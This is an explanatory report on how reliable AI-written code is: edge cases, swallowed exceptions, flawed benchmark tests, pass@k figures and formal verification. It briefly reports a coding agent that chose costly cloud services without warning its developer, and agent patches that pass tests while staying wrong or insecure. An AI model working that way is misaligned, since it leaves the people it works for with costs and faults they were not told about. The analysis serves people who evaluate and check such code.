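# How reliable is AI-written code in business-critical software? Edge cases, error handling and departures from the specification

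## What can go wrong: the main failures in one worked example

AI-written code is program text that a language model produces from instructions, usually in plain English. Early tools finished a line or a function while a programmer typed. Programmers now also use coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit a codebase over many steps. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it those tools and carries out its actions. An agent typically submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that someone reviews before merging. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, respondents estimated that agents had written about 47% of their last month's work code in full, and that they themselves had written about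 27% without any AI. These figures are self-reported, and the averages for the survey's three ways of writing code add up to 112%, so the 47% is best read as roughly half.

Some of that code goes into business-critical software, meaning software whose failure loses money, disrupts a service or puts people at risk. Examples include payment systems, ledgers (records of who has paid and who owes what), trading systems that place orders in a market, claims systems that work out what an insurer pays, and dispatch systems that send out ambulances or delivery vans. Whoever approves a change to one of these systems needs assurance, meaning confidence that the software meets its requirements, justified by evidence others can check.

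In business-critical software, the expensive failures tend to be the rare ones, because people find and fix the frequent ones early. A fault that occurs on every call shows up the first time anyone runs the program. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 calls, a hundred test calls will miss it 99.9% of the time, but a company that makes a million refunds a month will run into it about ten times a month. Each failure can also cancel out the earnings from many successful transactions. A payment company that earns 0.20 per transaction needs a hundred correct ones to recover a single overpayment of 20.00.

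A fault that gives no warning also keeps costing money until somebody notices it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud hosting for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services, without warning the developer. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost roughly $30. This mistake was in the configuration rather than the program logic, but a logic error can go unnoticed in the same way.

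### A refund function

A specification is a statement, formal or in plain language, of what a program must do, including what it must do when something fails. Here is a short one for a function that gives customers their money back:

> Refund a payment, in full or in part. The refunds on one payment must never total more than the amount captured. A repeated request must not trigger a second refund. Report success only after writing the refund to the ledger.

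The amount captured is what the company collected from the customer. Most of the difficulty lies in the edge cases, the inputs or situations at the limit of what the specification allows, such as a second partial refund, a request that a phone resends after losing its connection, or a ledger that stops responding halfway through a refund. Suppose the codebase already has a routine, `round_cents`, for rounding to whole cents, and a coding agent adds the Python below. The code is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. `gateway` stands for the outside service that moves the money.

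```python
from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_HALF_UP

def round_amount(amount):
    """Round to whole cents."""
    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)

def refundable_balance(payment):
    """Amount captured, less all earlier refunds."""
    return payment.captured - ledger.total_refunded(payment.id)

def refund(payment, amount, request_id):
    """Refund a payment in full or in part."""
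    amount = round_amount(amount)
    if amount <= 0 or amount > payment.captured:
        raise ValueError("Invalid refund amount")
    gateway.pay_out(payment.id, amount)
    try:
        ledger.record_refund(payment.id, amount)
    except Exception:
        pass  # the customer already has the money, so carry on
    return "ok"
```

At a glance, the code looks careful. It rejects zero and negative amounts, blocks refunds larger than what the customer paid, and includes error handling for ledger failures.

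The check on the amount is wrong, though. The specification allows a new refund *a* when *a* ≤ *C* − *R*, where *C* is the amount captured and *R* is the total of earlier refunds. The code tests only whether *a* ≤ *C*. Before the first refund *R* is zero, so the two conditions are the same and every test that makes a single call passes. A careful tester might try refunds of 60.00, 100.00 and 100.01 in separate tests against a captured payment of 100.00, and would get the right result each time. But if two refunds of 60.00 are requested for the same payment, the code allows both, and would allow a third. After the first two, the company has refunded 120.00 and overpaid by 20.00.

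This also matters for research, because researchers often grade generated code with hidden tests, which the code's author could not see. In benchmarks made from real projects, they can also compare the code with a reference patch, the human-written change that originally solved the task. If the hidden tests for `refund` only ever made one call per payment, the faulty code would pass them, a result known as a false pass.

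The function also breaks the rule about repeated requests. It never checks `request_id`, which is there to identify requests it has already served. If a phone loses its connection after a refund of 30.00 and sends the same request again, the customer gets 60.00. That total is under the 100.00 limit, so a correct limit check would not have prevented the second refund.

The next failure is in how the code handles ledger errors. In Python, `except Exception` catches almost any error, from a lost connection to a misspelled field name, and `pass` discards it. An error that is caught but neither handled nor reported is called a swallowed exception. Here, the function then returns "ok" for a refund that the company has paid but has no record of. The comment's reason for continuing has some merit, because the customer does have the money by then. Carrying on in a degraded state after an error is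 called fail-soft behaviour, and it suits a shop page that can load without its product recommendations. A refund should instead be fail-closed, meaning that the code stops and refuses to move any money if the ledger is down.

The missing record also undermines other checks. If a colleague repaired the limit by comparing the amount with `refundable_balance`, the check would look correct but could still allow too large a refund. After an unrecorded refund of 60.00, that helper still returns 100.00 instead of 40.00. A second refund of 60.00 would then go through, leaving the company 20.00 short again.

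Deleting the exception handler is not enough either, because the caller would get an error and try again, and the function would pay a second time. A sound version has to write to the ledger before it pays. It first checks the balance and the request identifier and reserves the amount, all in one indivisible step, because two requests that arrive together could otherwise both read a balance of 100.00. It then pays, marks the entry complete and returns "ok". If the payment goes through but the final write fails, the entry stays open and the caller gets an "outcome uncertain" reply. The next attempt finds the reservation and does not pay again.

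Defensive error handling is the code that guards against bad input and failed operations. A programmer or a model can leave out a check that the program needs, or add a handler that hides a fault. `refund` has both defects, and fixing one can produce the other. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes an omission in a Java method, written by ChatGPT, that swaps two elements of a list but doesn't handle positions outside the list. Omission is arguably the milder defect, since Java raises an error here before the method has changed anything, and the caller finds out. Wrapping the method in a handler that ignores the error would technically handle the bad positions, but the people who run the program would have no record of the failure to investigate.

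The rounding routine, `round_amount`, and the existing `round_cents` are duplicated logic, which means two or more pieces of code that do the same job, whether or not their text is alike. `round_amount` rounds ties up, so 2.525 becomes 2.53. Suppose `round_cents` rounds ties to the even digit, so 2.525 becomes 2.52. This convention is common in finance because it does not push totals steadily upwards. A refund of 12.5% on an order of 20.20 is exactly 2.525, so the customer receives 2.53 while the credit note from the rest of the system shows 2.52. The routines agree on every amount that is not a tie, and on half of the ties (both turn 2.535 into 2.54), so a handful of spot checks would probably find no difference. Neither routine breaks the specification, which doesn't mention rounding. But the system now rounds ties in two ways, and anyone who later changes the rule may change it in only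 one place.

The function `refundable_balance` computes the figure that the limit needs, but nothing calls it. Unused code, meaning functions, parameters or branches that no execution of the program needs, is often just clutter. Here it marks a missing safeguard, because the line that should use the function compares against `payment.captured` instead. A reviewer who skims the file could easily see the function and assume that the limit holds. Deleting it as dead code would leave the overpayment in place. The ignored `request_id` parameter also marks a missing safeguard.

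### Where these failures sit among other bugs

Gao and colleagues searched the literature in April 2025, reviewed 72 studies of bugs in AI-generated code, and sorted the bugs into eight categories. The last column below applies their definitions to the refund function.

| Category | Studies that discuss it | What belongs there | In the refund function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 56 | The program runs but does the wrong thing | Overpayment, double payment, false "ok" |
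| Syntax | 32 | The text breaks the rules of the programming language | None |
| Reliability | 21 | Slowness, crashes, incomplete exception handling | The ledger error handler |
| Code style and standards | 21 | The code works but is hard to read or maintain | Unused helper and parameter, second rounding routine |
| System | 19 | Memory, files, databases, permissions, configuration | None |
| Hallucination | 9 | Calls to functions or libraries that do not exist | None |
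| Test | 9 | Faults in the test code itself | None |
| Unspecified | 7 | Descriptions too vague to sort | None |

The counts measure what researchers chose to write about, which is different from how often models make each mistake. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, was the most common detection method in these studies, at 32%. A static tool can find an unused parameter in any program, but it can't tell whether the code applies the right refund limit.

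A second difficulty is that the categories group bugs by their form rather than their consequences. As an example of a code style problem, Gao and colleagues show a Python function that ChatGPT wrote to find how often the most frequent substring occurs within a range of lengths. The function takes a maximum length, `maxSize`, and never uses it. This is correct because every long substring contains a shorter one that occurs at least as often and has no more distinct letters, so the maximum cannot change the answer. A tool that flags `maxSize` as unused would give the same warning about an unused `request_id`, but code that ignores `request_id` pays people twice.

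*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) groups defects in a way that fits the refund function much more closely. It reports a review of five modules that control what AI agents may do. The review found 14 silent failures, 12 missing guards, 11 errors of meaning at a boundary (a permission for one session became permanent, for example) and 4 pieces of "dead correctness code", such as a correction for negative values that could never run. The evidence is thin, because these counts add up to 41 while the paper gives a total of 49, and because the reviewers derived the classes from the same five modules whose defects they then sorted. Still, "dead correctness code" is a good name for a balance helper that nothing calls because, unlike "code style", it draws attention to the missing protection.

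A much larger study, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), compared 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. In each pair, a person had written one function for an open-source project, and a model had written the other from the docstring, the short description at the head of the human version. The models' functions had roughly half the lines and half the branching, and their defects tended to be simple and repetitive, such as unused parameters. Fewer branches may well mean fewer checks, but part of the gap may come from the instructions, because the docstrings may have left out cases that the human programmers had learned about over the years. The main comparison also used older models. When Improta and colleagues tried the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, their tools reported defects on about two thirds of them. They had drawn those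 tasks from a benchmark of issue-prone functions, so the result does not show how often defects would occur in ordinary work.

Some kinds of bugs seem to fade as models improve. Gao and colleagues observed that low-level mistakes become rarer in stronger models while errors of logic and meaning become more prominent, though they cautioned that researchers had studied some models far more than others. The newest GPT model in their review was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two models. Bugs from the one with 7 billion parameters skewed toward type errors and misused interfaces, while bugs from the one with 20 billion skewed toward edge cases and broken constraints. This comparison is weak evidence at most, because both models are small and another model, GPT-4o, labelled the bugs.

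If the pattern does hold for current systems, the remaining bugs are the ones that are hard to diagnose. Gao and colleagues cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models for code. Respondents found syntax errors the easiest to identify and fix, but had difficulty diagnosing misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases.

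## Measuring reliability with tests: pass rates, repeated runs and weak test suites

Most published figures on the reliability of AI-written code come from hidden tests, and they are only as good as those tests.

### How a benchmark grades a change

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, which OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer once resolved with a pull request. Three annotators rated each candidate task, and OpenAI kept the 500 without major problems. Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, set out the grading steps for a newer benchmark of 202 tasks that follows the same pattern:

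1. The benchmark's builders take the project as it stood just before the fix. They split the old pull request into the reference patch and the tests that came with it.
2. They run the tests on the old code, then again with the reference patch applied. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second ("fail-to-pass") check the requested change. Tests that pass both times ("pass-to-pass") check that nothing else has broken.
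3. The agent gets the text of the issue and the old code, but neither the tests nor the reference patch. It works for as long as the limits allow and hands in a patch.
4. The grader applies that patch to a fresh copy of the project, throws away any changes the agent made to test files, adds the hidden tests and runs them.
5. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

The score is the share of tasks resolved, and it is calculated without anyone reading the patches. Separately, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has asked project maintainers to read patches that pass the tests.

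Current models have little room left to improve on SWE-bench Verified. On 1 September 2026 the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, all in the same harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that a major upgrade to the harness, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly, so a score reflects both the model and its set-up.

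Vals AI has since archived the benchmark. OpenAI had already abandoned it in February. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and contamination, which means that material from the tasks had leaked into the models' training data.

Models score further below the maximum on newer benchmarks. Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested them on 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) lists Opus 5.5 at 47.3, Gemini 4 Neon at 46.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 43.8, though Cognition sells a competing model. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) has the tasks closest to business-critical work, using licensed private company code for jobs such as billing and tax. The top model,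 Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, so replacing two of them could change that figure substantially.

Leading models therefore score from about 39% to 97%, depending on the tasks. Pigott chose the final 100 tasks because they are hard for current models, so the 67% score is weak evidence of how models perform on routine work. A company also can't infer much about how a model would perform on its own billing code from a 97% score on old public issues.

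### Repeated runs

The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because a model's output is partly random. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do.

To estimate them, a researcher runs the agent *n* times on a task, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the successes, *s*. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. Then:

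> pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
>
> pass^k = C(*s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The fraction in the first line is the share of picks that contain only failures, and the fraction in the second is the share that contain only successes. With five runs, four successes and *k* = 3, there are ten possible picks. All ten include a success, so pass@3 is 1. Four of them exclude the single failure, so pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate instead gives 0.8³, or about 0.51. That method overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky sample raises the cube more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

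If an agent has a 90% chance of passing every task on each try, and its tries are independent, its chance of passing a task at least once in eight tries (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 0.99999999. Its chance of passing all eight times (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

Now suppose the agent always fails one tenth of the tasks and always solves the rest. Its pass rate per try is still 90%, but repeated runs don't change the results, so pass@8 and pass^8 are both 0.90. The two agents can't be distinguished by pass rate per try alone.

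Real agents fall in between. Dobrovolskii and colleagues gave each model three tries per task. The last column below shows the cube of the one-try rate, which is the result we would expect if the tries were independent and every task were equally hard.

| Model | One try | At least one of three | All three | All three, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.5% | 89.1% | 73.8% | 54.2% |
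| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.4% | 82.2% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.7% | 87.1% | 63.4% | 43.4% |

Opus 5.5 solved 149 of the 202 tasks on every attempt, 31 on some attempts and 22 on none. Those 22 tasks accounted for about three fifths of its failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more tasks at least once than GPT-6.1 Sol did, but the share of tasks solved on every attempt was about ten percentage points higher for GPT-6.1 Sol. Consistent success was rarer on Pigott's 100 tasks, which each model attempted five times. On 80 of them, no model earned full credit all five times.

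A business that runs the agent once on each change should look at the single-try pass rate, pass@1. Over eight different changes, picked at random, the chance that all eight are right is 0.43 for both of the imaginary agents above, since the second agent will sooner or later be given a change from the tenth it gets wrong. How the failures are spread affects whether a second run can reveal them. The results of two runs will often differ if failures are scattered, which serves as a warning, but both runs will be wrong if failures are concentrated. Pass^k fits the narrower case of an agent that repeats the same job with nobody checking the result.

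Pass@k overstates an agent's reliability when its user can't tell which of the *k* attempts is correct. Agents can write tests to choose between their own attempts, but those tests are not yet good at it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, had 12 agent configurations write tests for 619 tasks, then ran the tests against 82,579 patches. Tests from GPT-5.6 Sol, the best at catching errors, rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches on average but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Its tests reproduced the bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on only 9.2% of tasks. That is a strict standard, since each task had about 130 patches. It also depends on the official tests being correct. In one task that Lu and colleagues examined, the official and agent-written tests disagreed over the order of some network addresses, which the issue had not specified.

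### Tests that are too weak

Incorrect code can pass a test suite that leaves part of the required behaviour unchecked. EvalPlus (2023) started the practice of strengthening benchmarks by adding tests, which it did for two collections of short functions. Two projects from 2026 added tests to SWE-bench Verified, and both used deliberately broken versions of the reference patch to find gaps in the tests.

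In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PROBE, a tool that makes small changes to the code around the reference patch. It either applies fixed rules (such as changing "and" to "or", or > to ≥) or asks a language model for a plausible but slightly wrong version. PROBE filters out variants that seem to behave the same as the original and runs the benchmark's own tests on the rest. Any variant that passes is a "survivor" and shows a gap in the tests. PROBE found survivors in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). More than half of the survivors differed from the reference patch in a condition, the kind of code that decides, for example, whether a refund is allowed.

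The researchers then studied a sample of 77 tasks to see why the tests had missed the variants. In 56% the tests covered too few inputs, and in 19% they did not run a code path that the fix had changed. In 17% the assertions were too weak, as when a test checked a list's contents but not its type. In the remaining 8% the tests ran in a clean environment that hid the problem.

The 77% is the share of tasks that could let a wrong patch through. To find out how many wrong patches agents had submitted, Li and colleagues used PROBE to generate new tests from the survivors. Each test had to pass on the reference patch, still pass when PROBE rewrote that patch in a different style, and fail on at least one survivor. This left 1,014 tests on 211 tasks. When Li and colleagues used them to regrade the ten leading agents with public patches, scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points.

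One of the rejected patches was meant to change how the function `escape()` formats text in Django, a framework for building websites. Another function, `urlize()`, reads that text, so the reference patch updated both. The agent's patch changed only `escape()`, but it passed the original tests because they never called `urlize()`. The new test ran the two functions together and checked the final link.

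In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) first traced which lines of code each patch affects and generated tests for the lines that no existing test reached. They then had a model write wrong patches that could pass the enlarged suite, and wrote further tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Two of the researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by cause and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed edge cases.

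The two projects reached different estimates of how many accepted patches are wrong. PROBE's tests rejected 329 of about 3,850, or roughly 8.5%, compared with nearly 20% for SWE-ABS. The choice of agents doesn't explain the gap, because the same leading agent, which combined ByteDance's TRAE tool with its Doubao model, lost 6.4 points under PROBE and 16.6 under SWE-ABS.

Some of the difference may come from real errors that PROBE missed, and some from SWE-ABS being too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%.

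Even some of the remaining tests are debatable. In the paper's main example, the reference patch converts a database password to text before using it, and 25 agent patches that skip this step fail a new test in which the password is a number. A robust program should probably handle that case, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention it. A fair reading of the two studies together is that roughly one in twelve to one in five accepted patches are wrong. That estimate applies to agents from 2025, and neither project regraded the models that now score above 95%.

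Using a harder benchmark does not solve the problem. When Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks in several languages, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on Verified.

### Tests that are too strict

Hidden tests also commonly reject correct fixes. They come from the pull request that fixed the issue, and developers wrote them to confirm that particular fix. In another Django issue, a date field crashed when somebody entered an enormous year. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that doesn't appear in the issue. A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

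In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) call such tests overspecified and used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find them. Each model read a task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models judged that some would fail. On 206 tasks already known to be overspecified or sound, the models caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 leading submissions to Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others.

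Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so the researchers tested the flags. Opus 5.5 loosened the requirements that the descriptions didn't support, and the researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. This time, 61% of them passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, so as a control, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% then passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably false passes of the same sort. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the gains from loosening, 33 to 60 extra tasks per submission, as an upper limit. One of the two judges also loosened the tests, which weakens the evidence.

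Human reviewers reached similar conclusions. OpenAI examined the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct work. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July 2026, leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI investigators supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

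A score of 97% is surprising given these findings. Claude Opus 5 failed about 15 of the 500 Verified tasks, so it must have passed at least 102 of the 117 that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, producing details like "0-0-0" that the descriptions leave out. It could have inferred some of these from the surrounding code, and others are choices that most programmers would make. But a model that had seen the original fixes in training would also get them right, so the score doesn't show whether the model remembered the fixes or worked them out.

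### What the two errors do to a score

Weak tests push scores up and strict tests push them down, and a simple formula shows how they combine. Let *p* be the share of an agent's changes that are correct, *t* the share of correct changes that the tests reject, and *w* the share of wrong changes that they accept. The reported score is then:

> *p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and the tests reject 10% of correct changes and accept 40% of wrong ones. Of all its changes, 72% are correct and pass, and 8% are wrong and pass, so the reported score is 80%. This matches the agent's true success rate because the test errors cancel out, but one in ten of the changes that pass is wrong.

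For a company that merges whatever passes, that last figure matters most. Overly strict tests don't lower it and only make the agent look worse than it is. The finding that many benchmark failures were really correct answers means the models are more capable than their scores reflected, but it's no reason to trust a change because it passed. Even with perfect tests, a benchmark of 500 tasks can't reveal a fault that appears once in 100,000 runs.

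Weak tests are also harder to find by reading than overly strict ones, because a reviewer can see an excessive demand in the test but has to think of the right input to notice a missing check. The engineers in OpenAI's audit chose low coverage as the main problem for only 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the AI investigators for 4.1%. SWE-ABS, which searches for wrong patches that pass the tests, found at least one for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reports a comparable rate on its Pro sample. The two counts use different standards, since OpenAI was looking for tasks bad enough to call broken.

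A buyer who has to rely on published scores could at least ask for the evidence behind them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, its checks for leaked tasks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of its tasks.

### Security flaws and crashes

A program can pass functional tests, which check whether it does its job, and still be vulnerable to attack. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks and collected 1,030 usable traces (records of runs). They counted a "silent failure" when the code parsed and passed the available functional checks but contained a vulnerability. They used a security scanner and a risk score to identify 252 candidates, of which manual review confirmed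 170.

In 82 of the 170, the agent left out a protection the task called for. In 52 it introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it added a defence that an attacker could get around. One agent had to repair a program that passed outside input to the operating system as a command. It added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests still passed because they used only harmless inputs.

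The 170 cases are 16.5% of the traces, but that is not a general rate for AI-written code. Every framework ran GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the researchers picked many of the tasks to fill out their categories. Four of the frameworks divide the work among several agents, and in 87 of their 115 silent failures, a reviewer agent had let the flaw through. The number of flaws the reviewers caught is unknown, because those flaws never became silent failures.

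Crashes should be easy to detect because the program stops and reports an error. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed. Seven models had written them in C, C++, Java and Rust as answers to 1,651 programming-contest problems. The most common runtime error overall was out-of-bounds access (reading or writing past the end of a list or before its beginning). It made up 60.0% of runtime errors in C++, 51.1% in C, 45.5% in Java and 28.1% in Rust. A typical example is a simple edge case in which a loop looks two places back in a list and fails on its first step because nothing is there.

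Rust's figure is lower mainly because another error, numeric overflow, makes up 44.0% of its total. Overflow happens when a result is too large for the space set aside for it. Rust's debug builds stop the program when this happens, but programs in C, C++ and Java generally continue with a wrong number. Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers, so the same mistake could count as an error in Rust but not in the other three.

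They also looked at what happened when a model saw the error and tried again, up to twice. For out-of-bounds access, 4.5% of the programs then passed all their tests, 67.5% still failed to compile or crashed, and 28.1% ran without crashing but gave wrong output. Feedback was therefore about six times as likely to turn the crash into a silent wrong answer as into a correct program. Overall, however, *PROBE* (2026), which introduced most of these programs and only shares its name with the test-strengthening tool, reports that feedback substantially improved correctness.

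None of the seven models is current, and contest problems are very different from the code in a payment system. The newest model, GPT-oss 120B, made 132 runtime errors in Java, while the weakest made 924. The errors were still of much the same kind, with out-of-bounds access accounting for 42% of GPT-oss 120B's errors and 50% of the weakest model's.

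## Checking code against formal specifications

In formal verification, somebody writes down what a program has to do in a language that a computer can check, and software then tries to prove that the code does it. A proof can rule out a fault such as out-of-bounds access for every possible input, including inputs that no tester would think to try. Researchers have begun to apply this method to code that language models write.

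### What a verifier proves

A formal specification usually has a precondition, which must hold when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. For the refund function, let *C* be the amount captured, *R* the amount already refunded, *a* the amount requested and *R′* the total refunded after the call. A precondition could require *a* > 0 and 0 ≤ *R* ≤ *C*. A postcondition could require *R′* = *R* + *a* ≤ *C* if the function returns "ok", and *R′* = *R* if it rejects the request.

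The faulty code fails this specification, because a second refund of 60.00 takes *R′* past *C*. Nobody has to think of testing two refunds in a row, because the verifier considers every *R* that the precondition allows. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) gives the general form of what a verifier proves, here in words:

> For all states *s* and *t*, if *s* meets the precondition and running the program from *s* ends in *t*, then *s* and *t* together meet the postcondition.

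The guarantee applies only to runs that end. A program that loops forever satisfies any postcondition, so termination needs its own proof.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, work through a real case from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A user had reported that one style of histogram ran off the edge of its chart. Matplotlib was computing the bounding box, the rectangle that encloses the plot, from a simplified list of points, so parts of the plot fell outside it. The specification describes the correct box. An empty list of points has no box, and for any other list:

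> *xmin* ≤ *x* ≤ *xmax* and *ymin* ≤ *y* ≤ *ymax* for every point (*x*, *y*)
>
> at least one point has *x* = *xmin*, at least one has *x* = *xmax*, and likewise for *ymin* and *ymax*

A box a thousand times too large would satisfy the first line. The second line requires every side to touch a point, so each list has exactly one correct box.

The repaired code gets its points from another function, which the fix doesn't change. Proving that function correct too would mean proving everything it calls, and so on through the library. The specification instead includes an axiom (a statement assumed without proof) that the function returns exactly the original points, in order, when simplification is turned off. The repaired code, rewritten in the proof language Lean, starts with a box around the first point and widens it whenever a later point falls outside. The proof shows that this loop produces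 the right box for a list of any length.

### Building SWE-Proof

Ma and colleagues did the same for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Language models wrote the specifications, code and proofs, in roughly this order:

1. An agent reads the issue, the old code, the reference patch and the hidden tests. It writes a specification and two translations of the code, one with the fix (the reference implementation) and one with the bug.
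2. It writes axioms for functions that the fix calls but leaves alone. A test program then calls the real functions on random and awkward inputs, and a single violation sends the axiom back.
3. The verifier has to accept the reference implementation and reject the buggy one. It also has to reject at least 80% of the copies of the reference implementation in which one operator has been changed.
4. A harness compares the reference implementation with the real patched code on generated inputs. Over the 500 tasks it made 129.8 million comparisons and found no disagreement.
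5. Agents that have not seen the reference patch attack the result. They try to write wrong code that the verifier accepts, to find a case where the specification contradicts the issue, or to work out the fix from the specification. A successful attack sends the task back for revision.

Each task has four versions. Three are for verifiers: Nagini, which checks annotated Python; Velvet, which checks a small language embedded in Lean; and Lean itself. The fourth is in EARS, a structured form of plain English with sentences such as "when this happens, the system shall do that". No tool can prove that code satisfies an EARS document.

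These versions don't all cover the same behaviour, even for a tiny fix. In one Django task, the program has to clear an object's identifier after deleting the object from the database. The Nagini version requires the object to stay unchanged if the database rejects the deletion. The Velvet version takes the number of deleted rows as given and doesn't describe the deletion. The English version requires that clearing the identifier not cause an extra database query, but none of the formal versions does. All four passed the checks, so a correct specification can still leave out the failure case, which may be the case that matters for a payment system.

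### Results for Claude Opus 4.8

Ma and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same tasks with different amounts of help. The ranges in the table cover the three verifiers. In every row except the first, the two results columns come from separate runs, so a figure in the right column can be slightly higher than the one to its left.

| What the agent worked from | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the tests and a further check |
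|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | 58.2% (audit) |
| A formal specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% (proof) |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% (proof) |
| An EARS specification it wrote itself | 84.2% | 57.2% (audit) |
| A correct EARS specification | 97.8% | 80.0% (audit) |

In the audit, a model searched each passing patch for behaviour that differed from the reference patch. A difference counted only if a test failed on the agent's patch and passed on the reference. Of the 425 patches that had passed the hidden tests, 291 survived the audit and 134 did not. Those 134 are about 31.5% of the passing patches, or 26.8% of all 500 tasks. Ma and colleagues describe the 26.8% as a share of the passing patches, which understates their result. A remark in their appendix that this audit "has not been run" contradicts the main results and may be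 left over from a draft. The same passage reports a similar rate for patches from the EARS runs, where the audit confirmed violations in 122 of 421 (29.0%).

A correct formal specification raised the average pass rate to 95.1%. Some of that gain came from knowing where to edit, because the specification names the functions involved. In the main results, the pass rate was 88.2% when the agent knew only the location, 6.9 points lower than with the specification. But four repeated runs in the appendix averaged 92.3% with the location alone and 96.5% with the Nagini specification, a difference of about four points. On the 71 tasks whose fix touches more than one file, the specification did not improve the pass rate over the location alone.

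Some specifications also contain information that the issue lacks. In one scikit-learn task, the issue suggests capping a threshold at one, but the reference patch sets it to infinity and the hidden test requires that value. A specification that matches the test therefore has to include it. Depending on the verifier, between 11 and 37 of the 500 tasks needed a specification that revealed such information.

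The gain did not extend to larger tasks. On 242 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 resolved 61.2% from the issue alone and 55.8–59.9% with a correct formal specification. Reference patches in SWE-Bench Pro change an average of 146 lines, compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified, but the specifications describe no more functions. Ma and colleagues suggest that a specification of the core behaviour draws the agent's attention to one part of the edit, presumably away from the rest. The EARS version, which can cover more behaviour, raised the pass rate to 73.1%.

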